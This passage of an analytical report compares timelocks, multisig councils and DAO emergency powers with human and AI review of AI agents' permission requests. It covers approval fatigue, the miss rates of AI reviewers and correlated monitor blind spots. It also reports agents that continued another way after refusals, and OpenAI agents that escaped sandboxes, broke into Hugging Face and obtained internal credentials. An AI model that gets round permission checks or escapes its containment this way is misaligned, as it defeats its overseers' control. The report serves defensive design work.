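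Teams often choose a timelock of 24 or 48 hours. Comparing that delay with the time defenders needed, or would have needed, in these incidents gives a rough check of the choice.

| Incident | Time needed | Is 24 hours enough? | Is 48 hours enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, if the team had reacted as fast as it did to the theft | About 2.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Chainflip's Ethereum vault | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
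| Proposal 289, to record votes before the payment | About 45 hours | No | Yes, by about 3 hours |
| Ronin | Six days | No | No |
| Proposal 289, to stop the payment by a vote | About seven days | No | No |
| Proposal 62 | Nobody stopped it in about a week | No | No |

These times range from a few hours to more than a week, so they don't show that 24 or 48 hours is generally better than other lengths. At Chainflip and Ronin, the delay would have had to apply to withdrawals. Proposal 289 is the only incident in which 48 hours was clearly better than 24, but that was for a reason specific to Compound, whose rules recorded balances after 44 hours. If Arr00 had taken five hours instead of one to submit the counterproposal, 48 hours might not have been enough either.

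Five incidents can't show whether delays make protocols safer. A proper test would compare protocols with similar monitoring but different delays, and count both the harmful changes that defenders cancelled and those that took effect.

A team can still work out its own minimum delay. If a security council can cancel changes, the delay has to cover the time the council needs to act on a weekend when its members are slow to respond. If only another vote can cancel a change, the delay has to be longer than the entire voting process, which at Compound would mean more than seven days. Few teams would accept that for every change, which is a good reason to appoint someone who can cancel changes without a vote.

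### Publishing a fix before it takes effect

Critics of timelocks object that a delay can help attackers. A queued repair is public, so anyone can compare the new code with the old and find the flaw. If writing an attack takes a day and the repair has to wait for two, attackers can exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

OpenZeppelin learned of a flaw in its timelock on August 21, 2021, and privately alerted the projects it could identify on August 24. It waited until August 26 to publish the fix because an earlier release would have let attackers work out the flaw. The alert told projects that the timelock had a vulnerability and advised them to remove untrusted executors, but it did not explain how the flaw worked.

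That left about 51 hours between the private alert and the public fix. Removing an executor was a change to the timelock, so it normally had to wait in the queue. A project with a two-day delay had to queue the removal within about three hours of the alert to be safe before the fix appeared. OpenZeppelin had identified only 20 projects by name among the 47 copies at greatest risk, so some owners probably received no alert.

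Supporters of timelocks reply that an emergency group can pause the system while the repair waits. Attackers who study the pending fix then can't exploit the flaw, because the part of the system that contains it is no longer running. Madhwal and colleagues describe how Aave paused the affected markets in November 2023 after learning of a vulnerability. Aave left the recovery to its ordinary governance process, so the emergency group did not need the power to change any code.

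This reply fails for Proposal 62, because Compound's pause guardian couldn't pause the function that was losing money. Designers of a pause therefore have to consider payments, claims and rewards as well as the more obvious loans and trades. A pause also has to come early, because it can't recover money that has already left. White reports that Hydration, a blockchain for financial applications, paused its network in December 2026 after an attacker had drained about $2.23 million and moved part of it to Ethereum.

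A long pause can also harm users. A repair through Compound's full process would keep them waiting for at least a week, perhaps unable to reach their money. zkSync, a network built on top of Ethereum, limits how long a freeze can last. Its security council can lift a freeze at any time, the freeze ends automatically when the repair takes effect, and anyone can lift it once the freeze period has passed, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2024). The version OpenZeppelin reviewed also removed the required gap between freezes, making it easier for the council to keep the network frozen.

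The objection is weaker for a company that changes its AI agents' permissions, because the company can keep its queue private. It still applies if the agent, or an attacker who has hijacked it, can read the queue through the agent's account.

### What slow approval costs

Slow approval delays routine changes every week, though its effects are most visible in emergencies. In the year before Compound recruited more active delegates in 2024, about 8% of its proposals failed to reach a quorum, according to a review by Compound's governance working group. The protocol's risk managers had to resubmit them. A proposal that missed the quorum failed only after five days, so with a second attempt the process took at least 12 days instead of seven. A change meant to protect Compound from a volatile asset could therefore take effect too late.

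The group sought to increase participation and left the delay unchanged. The DAO lent 250,000 COMP in voting power to eight active participants, and average turnout rose from 508,000 votes to 713,000. The extra votes helped honest proposals pass more reliably and made hostile ones harder and more expensive to pass, whereas a lower quorum would have made both easier to pass. The group believed that Compound had been less than a week away from having enough trusted votes to defeat Proposal 289, which passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

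Improving the approval process can also interrupt it. Compound's proposal to upgrade its voting software included a request that people submit no new proposals until the upgrade took effect, around February 4, 2025. An urgent repair during that time would have had to wait for the upgrade or disrupt it.

Another proposal, published by Compound, would speed up routine changes by letting a council of five parties adjust Compound's markets on three other blockchains without a full vote. Token holders who objected could extend the waiting period by three days with 200,000 votes or cancel the change with 400,000. But a change would pass if too few people objected, so the arrangement relies on delegates to read changes that are nearly always routine.

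The plan also shows how hard it is to decide which changes are routine. The council could set interest rates and borrowing limits and accept new assets as collateral. The thieves who attacked Drift used that last power to borrow against a token they had invented. Adding an established asset with a low limit may well deserve a fast route, but attackers can use the same permission to empty a market if there is no cap on how much people can borrow against the new asset.

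## Data across many protocols: concentrated votes and emergency powers

Incident reports mostly cover protocols that attackers have already targeted, but studies that measure many protocols can show how common the same weaknesses are elsewhere. Madhwal and colleagues measured voting power on October 5, 2026, and found that in most of the DAOs they could assess, one delegate had enough votes to meet the quorum alone.

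### How few delegates hold the votes

The researchers began with all 7,864 organizations listed on Tally, the voting website. Fewer than half had ever made a proposal. Removing test versions, tokens on test networks and duplicates left 636. The study also looked at token prices, and the researchers could match only 80 of the remaining DAOs to a price history. Further checks left 54, of which 52 had usable data on delegates.

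The sample includes only DAOs with a price history, a requirement that is unrelated to how votes are distributed but probably favors projects that have survived. It also leaves out DAOs that vote only outside the blockchain. Even so, only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year.

In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6% of the delegated votes, and two delegates were enough to control half. The five largest held 88.7%, and the ten largest held 97.8%.

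Madhwal and colleagues could compare these holdings with a working quorum in 38 DAOs. In 24 of them (63%), the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The same was true of 14 of the 23 DAOs that had voted recently, so abandoned projects don't explain the result.

In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated vote, so nothing could pass until holders delegated more tokens. But anyone who brought enough new tokens to meet the quorum alone would outvote all the existing delegates combined.

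Delegation concentrated power further in 13 of 18 protocols and spread it out in five, according to a summary of a 2026 *Frontiers in Blockchain* study by Proof of Talk, a conference organizer. The study compared votes with token holdings.

### Why a large delegate is not yet a captured vote

A delegate who can meet the quorum alone may still lose the vote. The largest delegate may be trusted by thousands of token holders, and may vote against the second largest. Evidence of quorum capture would have to come from particular votes, such as a side payment or a sudden transfer of tokens before a deadline. Madhwal and colleagues measured only who could do what on one day, which they call structural exposure.

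A large delegate can even be a safeguard. ENS's stopgap contract could only vote against proposals, so it would have made capture harder while raising the measured concentration of votes.

The risk is still serious when few people vote. A delegate with 41.6% of the votes loses if others cast more than about 71% of the remaining votes against him. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that people cast an average of only 34% of delegated votes. If the other delegates voted at that rate and all opposed him, he would win by about two to one. A contested proposal can draw more voters, as Compound's Proposal 289 did, but only if someone alerts them in time.

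Even if the largest delegate is honest, a thief who steals their key can cast their votes, so in these DAOs that key deserves almost as much protection as an administrator's.

The measurements could also understate the problem. One person may control several delegate addresses, and an attacker who borrows votes or bribes voters for a single proposal won't show up in a snapshot taken on another day.

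### Other weaknesses measured in 2024

Feichtinger and colleagues looked beyond voting power. They defined seven risk factors and assessed 26 DAOs, mostly using data from March 31, 2024.

| Risk factor | What they found in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Voters who don't take part | People used 34% of delegated votes on average |
| Tokens that are easy to buy | In 17 DAOs, the exchange Uniswap had enough tokens for sale to make a proposal; in two, enough to exceed the average number of votes cast |
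| A large treasury | Ampleforth's, excluding its own tokens, was worth five times all its delegated votes |
| Badly chosen settings | The wait before voting ranged from about 12 seconds to three days |
| Concentrated holdings | In three DAOs, one delegate had a majority of delegated votes; in six, some account held more tokens than everyone had delegated |
| Risky code | Some tokens had a function for creating more of them, which an attacker could use after taking control |
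| Poor communication | No DAO had a more reliable way to reach voters than X, Telegram or Discord |

The figures for tokens on sale are minimums because they leave out centralized exchanges, where an attacker could buy more.

These weaknesses make each other worse. An account that holds more tokens than the total delegated can take over most easily when voting opens almost immediately and nobody can reach the other holders.

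Smaller DAOs tended to be at greater risk. The two studies cover different sets of DAOs, so they can't show whether concentration has risen or fallen since 2024. But turnout seems to have stayed low. In the median DAO of the 2026 sample, people voted with 4.3% of all tokens.

### How quickly emergency powers work

Some protocols give a small group the power to act before a vote could finish. Elem and Talmon gathered 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 to see how well such powers work. They set aside 10 economic collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, and 94 others where they judged intervention infeasible. Emergency powers could in principle have helped in the remaining 601 incidents, which cost $9.6 billion, and were used in 130 of them.

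Those 130 cases make up 22% of the incidents but 78% of the losses, so people intervene mainly in large thefts, or at least record those interventions better. Elem and Talmon then chose 52 cases whose timing and outcome they could verify.

| Who intervened | Cases | Median time to contain the incident | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
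| A council or committee with delegated powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or similar collective process | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The order of the response times is believable even with so few cases, because a vote that has to stay open for three days can't stop a theft in half an hour. The measured times are probably too short, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert. That leaves out the period before anyone noticed, which was six days at Ronin.

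Half an hour can also be too slow. The thieves at Drift finished withdrawing money in about 12 minutes, and Beanstalk's attacker needed a single transaction. Radiant Capital's council stopped lending on three blockchains 114 minutes after the theft began, by which time about $50 million had been stolen.

The median success score was 26% when defenders restricted one function or particular accounts, compared with 10% when they stopped a whole protocol or network. The narrower interventions were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. Defenders may choose a wide shutdown when an attack is already worse or harder to understand, so these figures don't prove that narrow powers work better, but they do suggest that a protocol loses little by building them.

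#### Why votes have the highest success rate

The 88% figure is the average of five scores (100, 100, 100, 73 and 66), not the share of votes that stopped a theft. In most of the five cases, the vote came after the emergency.

In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators soon froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' two addresses. A later vote, with 90.9% of the staked tokens in favor, authorized the recovery of the frozen money. The vote's score of 73 is almost exactly the percentage of the stolen money that the validators had already frozen, so the score seems to measure what the freeze achieved before the vote.

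Gnosis Chain's vote similarly recovered $9.4 million that an earlier freeze had trapped. In 2016, Ethereum's community changed the blockchain's history to undo a theft from an early investment fund called The DAO. These decisions concerned money that could still be recovered. The clearest case of a vote serving as the emergency response involved no theft. It took place at MakerDAO in 2023, when the stablecoin USDC lost its peg to the dollar.

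Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the five cases are a mixed group and shouldn't serve as a benchmark for containment. The selection also favors votes in another way, because a theft that ends before anyone can organize a vote leaves no vote to score, while a pause that comes too late counts against the keyholders who tried it.

Councils' apparent lead over fixed keyholders is fragile too. If one of the nine council cases had been a complete failure instead of a complete success, the average would have dropped from 54% to 43%, removing two-thirds of the lead. The cases also aren't all separate events, since the November 2025 attack on the exchange Balancer led to several of the interventions in the paper, including the Gnosis vote.

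*Legitimate Overrides*, the forum post about the same data, reports that the success rate rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025 and concludes that the industry is quickly becoming professional. That may be true, but if the rate is weighted by money, one or two large rescues, such as the one on Sui, could account for much of the rise.

#### Whether losses follow a power law

Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that Elem and Talmon considered preventable. They also argue that losses follow a power law, meaning that the chance of a loss falls slowly enough with its size that huge losses remain a real possibility. They cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a distance of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation.

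That result normally counts against the curve. The distance, here 15 percentage points, is the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the losses came from the fitted curve. With 601 incidents, a gap of more than about 5.5 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the power law it is meant to support, unless the p-value comes from some other comparison.

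The concentration of losses doesn't depend on the curve, so it is still a good reason to design emergency powers for rare, enormous thefts. But the curve can't reliably predict how often a theft larger than any so far will happen, so a designer who puts losses into Elem and Talmon's cost formula should try several worst cases.

### The power to pause and the power to change

Emergency powers differ most in what they allow. A pause normally leaves money and code where they are, so if it is mistaken or malicious, users lose access for a while. Someone who can replace the code, however, can take all the money. Madhwal and colleagues warn against treating a narrow pause role as equivalent to an unrestricted upgrade key. They recommend recording what each emergency body can do, for how long, and who can review or revoke its powers.

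| Emergency body | Threshold | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum's security council | 9-of-12 | Make any software upgrade, without delay in an emergency |
| Aave's guardian for its markets | 4-of-7 | Use emergency administrator powers over the markets |
| Aave's guardian for its votes | 5-of-9 | Veto a malicious change that voters have approved |
| Lido's circuit-breaker committee | 3-of-6 | Pause certain core contracts for a limited time |
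| ENS's security council | 4-of-8 | Cancel a queued change |

The body with the widest power needs three-quarters of its members to agree, while the others need only half or slightly more. Drift combined the dangerous settings, so two of its five council members could appoint a new administrator immediately.

#### Arbitrum's council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets nine members of the network's twelve-member council install any software upgrade immediately in a security emergency, but requires them to publish a full explanation afterwards. Nine members can also approve routine upgrades without a vote of token holders, but those upgrades must wait more than 11 days, which gives users time to leave.

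Arbitrum DAO raised the threshold for routine upgrades while considering the requirements of L2BEAT, a research project that grades such networks. According to Proof of Talk, Arbitrum's current grade requires that nobody can force through or permanently block certain messages without compromising at least 75% of the council.

If each member independently has a 10% chance of being broken, as Buterin assumes, the chance that nine of the twelve are broken is about one in six million. The chance that four or more are broken, which would leave the council unable to act, is 2.6%. The first figure would be far too low if the same deception could fool many members at once. To keep the members independent, the constitution says that no more than three should come from any one organization. If voters follow that rule, nine signatures must come from at least three organizations, and no single organization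 can block a decision.

The election rules also make the council slow to capture. Token holders elect six members at a time, in elections a year apart, so an attacker who wins all six seats in one election still has only six of the nine needed. Votes cast in the first week of the final round count fully, and the weight of later votes falls steadily to zero over the next two weeks. Someone who bought tokens minutes before the end, as Neutron's attacker did, would have almost no influence.

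Once nine members agree, however, little can stop them. Software can't verify that an emergency is real, so that condition depends on the members' honesty. Nine members can also remove the other three and appoint replacements, who serve until the next election for those seats. Token holders can vote to reduce the council's powers, but the full process takes at least 42 days, and the council could replace the software in the meantime.

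#### Bodies that can only stop things

At worst, ENS's council could do much less damage. ENS DAO created it because few people voted relative to the size of the treasury. A captured council could block its own removal, so ENS allowed anyone to revoke its power after two years. A later ENS proposal lets token holders vote to extend the term, but the council can't extend it by itself. A captured council could therefore paralyze ENS only for a time, and it couldn't empty the treasury.

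*Discussion*, a proposal for the staking service stake.link, divides the powers further. An automated monitor could stop transfers or freeze a limited number of accounts, but it couldn't reverse either step or upgrade the code. Restoring normal service would require approval from token holders and a council, followed by a timelock. A pause or freeze would end after 14 days unless the same bodies extended it, so a faulty monitor couldn't lock users out indefinitely.

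Even a narrow freeze has to block every way of moving the funds. Sonic, another blockchain, froze the suspected Balancer thief's accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money there was moved out anyway, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not signed permissions that let another account move the tokens.

#### When the power to pause runs out

Balancer lost more than $100 million in that attack, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). The thief exploited a rounding error in certain trading pools. Balancer's team could pause these pools for a limited period, after which nobody could. Balancer set this limit to assure users that eventually nobody would control the pools.

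The period had ended for version 5 of the pools but not for version 6. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that automatic controls responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. The version 5 pools stayed open. ForkLog reports that they suffered most of the damage, while version 6 avoided extensive losses.

This comparison is stronger evidence for a pause than the success rates are, because the same attack hit both versions and the same defenders responded. It is still imperfect, since the pools may have differed in size or in how soon the thief reached them.

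Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the code has passed security milestones, such as a formal proof that it works as intended or a long-running bug bounty. But the version 5 pools had run for years without anyone exploiting this flaw, so years without an incident would have been poor grounds for giving up the pause. Requiring voters to renew the power regularly would keep it available and let them withdraw it, but someone would have to remember the renewal date, as Compound's two gaps show.

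#### Sky's abandoned shutdown

MakerDAO, now called Sky, had a far more drastic emergency power. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, anyone could deposit the project's MKR tokens in a special contract, and once the deposits reached a set amount, anyone could shut down the whole system. The shutdown didn't need a majority because one of its purposes was to protect users if an attacker captured the vote.

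People who deposited tokens to trigger the shutdown lost them permanently, whether or not it went ahead, and after a hostile takeover they couldn't expect the new majority to refund them. The deposits were also public. An attacker who saw them building up could use a vote to disable the shutdown contract before they reached the required amount, so defenders had to organize in secret.

That May, Sky (2025) disabled the contract by setting the required deposit to infinity, as part of a larger move to a new voting token. Elem and Talmon attribute the decision to the danger of malicious shutdowns and the difficulty of unwinding the system.

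The same vote added Protego, a tool for cancelling changes during the delay, which was then 48 hours. ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* describes an extreme mode in which voters give Protego control of the queue and anyone can then cancel any change. Sky has also prepared emergency actions that skip the delay. Each action covered in ChainSecurity's *Sky DSSEmergencySpells Audit* does one narrow thing, such as stopping a price feed or the auctions of users' collateral.

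These tools disrupt far less than a complete shutdown, but they don't fully replace it. A minority could trigger the shutdown, but defenders need enough votes to activate Protego, and an attacker who has captured the vote can outvote them.

Lido protects minorities by adding extra delay only to changes that enough users oppose. Proof of Talk explains that opponents can lock up their deposits in protest. If they lock up 1% of the money in Lido's Ethereum service, the change waits five extra days, and the extra wait grows to 45 days as the share approaches 10%. At 10%, the change can't take effect until the protesters have withdrawn their money.

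## Surveys and usage data: how well AI agents' permission requests are reviewed

Thieves used elaborate schemes to deceive multisig signers, but people who supervise AI agents may approve a bad request without being deceived, because they see so many requests that they stop reading them. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Requiring more approvals adds less protection when each reviewer barely looks at the request.

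Most of the evidence on agents concerns single actions, such as running a command. Permission changes are rarer and may get more attention, so the figures below probably understate how well people review them.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The 107 survey respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered questions about these requests.

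Fewer than half of the 107 respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while about a third said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test.

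Their willingness to grant a permission depended on what it covered and where the agent was running.

| Attitude | What respondents had in mind |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access (98.1%), an isolated environment (82.2%), clearly limited scope (81.3%), a tool or vendor they trust (57.0%) |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files (69.2%), a request that doesn't fit the task (67.3%) |
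| Would never grant | Sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), full administrator rights (56.1%), deletion (23.4%) |

These are sensible rules of thumb, and they let reviewers focus on the requests that can do the most damage. Three-quarters of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But a harmful request can pass all these tests. For example, an agent with read-only access can leak a password if it can read the password and reach the internet.

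The respondents were volunteers who described their own diligence, and the researchers found many of them through professional contacts and online forums. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have grown careless.

### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

People discussing approval fatigue often cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced the AI reviewer that replaces most of those prompts. Anthropic mentions the figure in passing and doesn't say how many users or what period it covers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

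If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all of them. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, more than Claude Code's users do. A reviewer who refused 30 of the 1,000 at random would approve 97% and probably miss all ten bad ones. Judging how careful reviewers are therefore requires knowing how many requests should have been refused, as well as the approval rate.

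According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. The settings are better evidence of how closely users review requests, because rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for improvements.

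The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

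The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with files at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify changing its product's default. But the testers had equally little to lose throughout, so low stakes can't easily explain why they did so much worse later. Infrequent requests would probably get a better review than the fiftieth prompt of the day, although testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

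These rates allow a rough estimate of how much extra approvers would help. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of bad requests and any one of them can block a request, three reviewers catch about 35% and five catch about half. At the late-session rate of 5%, three reviewers catch only 14%. A team whose reviewers are this inattentive would gain more by sending them fewer requests than by adding approvers.

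AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and recommends letting agents read data freely while reserving human review for riskier operations. It also recommends using fixed rules rather than a language model to sort requests by risk, because malicious text could cause a model to mark a dangerous request as harmless.

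### What reviewers see

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the facts to make a good decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look right, and the approval prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

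The researchers tested whether a better display would help. They split 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
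| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the information may have reduced bad approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could range from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Rearranging made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

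Real reviewers would probably do worse, because bad requests are much rarer outside the experiment. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people tend to miss rare targets more often, such as tumors on X-rays or knives in luggage.

Current prompts often resemble the top row of the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Approvals were automatic in 80 of the 105, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but executes whatever code the script contains. These reports are evidence that the weakness exists outside the laboratory, but we can't use them to estimate how often uninformative prompts lead to harm.

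### Which permissions users can take back

A reviewer's mistake matters less if somebody can reverse it. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those do so only between sessions. Another two systems adjust their rules based on what users allow or deny, but don't let them undo the changes. This is risky if many approvals come from fatigue, because the system would then learn a preference the user never had.

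Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These generally let users change their settings, but with some gaps:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies were the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.
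- Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that action to "Needs approval". The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT needed elsewhere.

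These products change quickly, so the faults may since have been fixed. But they show that the permissions listed on a settings page can differ from the ones the software enforces.

Refusing a request can also achieve less than the user expects. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who denies an agent access to a password file may want to rule out only that file or any use of the password, and a refusal alone doesn't show which.

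### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of permission prompts, but they don't necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

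People who decided on every action themselves allowed 40% of the seven actions. In a second group, an AI reviewer handled some actions and referred the rest to people. It referred all seven, and people allowed 46% of them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 60% of the seven went ahead.

The third group did worst mainly because its members postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. It's unclear from Yan's data why they approved more than the other groups. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups said they felt in control.

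Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The excessive action approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which at least 84% of each group allowed. Many people would want an agent to make that call. Also, no real money or data was at stake.

Yan also suggested a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user could cancel, but did not test it. The experiments by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues didn't make reviewers wait either. The evidence for delaying an agent's permission changes therefore still comes mainly from decentralized finance.

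### Whether a second reviewer helps

Evidence on second reviewers comes from other fields. Cymek's two experiments used a visual search task modeled on breast-cancer screening. In each, about 20 people inspected images alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so the second inspection helped even when it was less thorough.

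Pairs don't always monitor better than individuals. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In one study of a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs checked so much less that together they covered no more than one person working alone. In these cases both people watched at the same time, which may have led to the kind of shirking that Sagan warned of among guards. Approval software that shows who has already signed may also lead to shirking.

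Two nurses often check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study in which errors fell 29%, from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse to 2.12 with two, although the study's authors doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients. A later systematic review, which *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarizes, found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies in that review didn't establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

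A second nurse's signature can follow either an independent check or a "primed" one, in which the nurse merely confirms what the first nurse found. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* draws this distinction and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the reasons nurses skip the procedure. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant completed one of the seven steps in a double-check.

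Evidence from these fields suggests that a second reviewer usually helps, but much less than the binomial formula predicts. The benefit is probably greatest when the second reviewer decides without seeing the first decision. However, visual inspection and drug checks differ from reading a permission request, so the size of the benefit for agents' requests is unknown.

### AI models as reviewers

Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that were also shown to the 1,053 testers, and it did equally well in long and short sessions. The main argument for AI approvers is that a model can examine every action within seconds, without tiring.

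The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Adding a tester's judgment to the AI's would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI missed. They caught only six, which suggests that people and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same commands.

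The reviewer did less well on real cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions during employees' work, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic says the feature should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

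#### Two models checking each other

*AI Security Priorities* advises against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because models trained on similar data probably have the same blind spots and the same malicious text may fool both. It recommends human review, hardware-enforced limits, or mathematical proofs of a system's security properties, because these are less likely to fail in the same way as the agent.

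Anthropic's design addresses part of this problem. Its reviewer model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and malicious text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. The two models may still miss the same problems because Anthropic trained both, possibly in similar ways.

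*AI Security Priorities* supports its argument with reasoning rather than measurements. The correlation of about 0.3 described earlier, between two steps of an AI security agent, gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Two reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous commands would both miss the same 1.2% if their errors were independent, and about 4% with that correlation. If they were identical, both would miss the same 11% and the second would add nothing. The correlation comes from a single system, so it may be quite different for models from two different companies.

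Two people would provide stronger assurance than two AI reviewers only if they paid attention. If two of Anthropic's testers reviewed each command independently, 75% of the dangerous ones would get past both. For routine prompts, two AI reviewers would probably catch far more than two tired people, even if the AI reviewers' errors were correlated. Changes to an agent's permissions are rarer, so a team can ask two well-informed people to study each one.

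Deliberate attacks are another reason to keep a person involved. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An attacker who finds a trick that works can use it against every customer who relies on the same reviewer, whereas fooling one developer doesn't make it much easier to fool the next.

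#### A person who checks after a machine

People can become less attentive when they review alongside an AI. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect correctly for three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

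The students who followed the robot still uncovered almost the whole surface of each board and took their time. They seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, so an organization could not detect this problem from a log of how long a reviewer kept a request open.

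## AI agents in use: permission failures and the approval rules in place

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached systems that nobody had approved for them, without requesting permission or waiting for an answer. A delay or a second approver could have helped only if someone had formally expanded the agents' permissions, because reviewers can refuse only changes that someone requests. These safeguards could not have stopped agents that used rights they already had or got past the software that was supposed to limit them.

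### Access that nobody approved

#### OpenAI's research computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and reduced their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By July 19 they also had administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says they obtained credentials for other internal services there and set up public entry points that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

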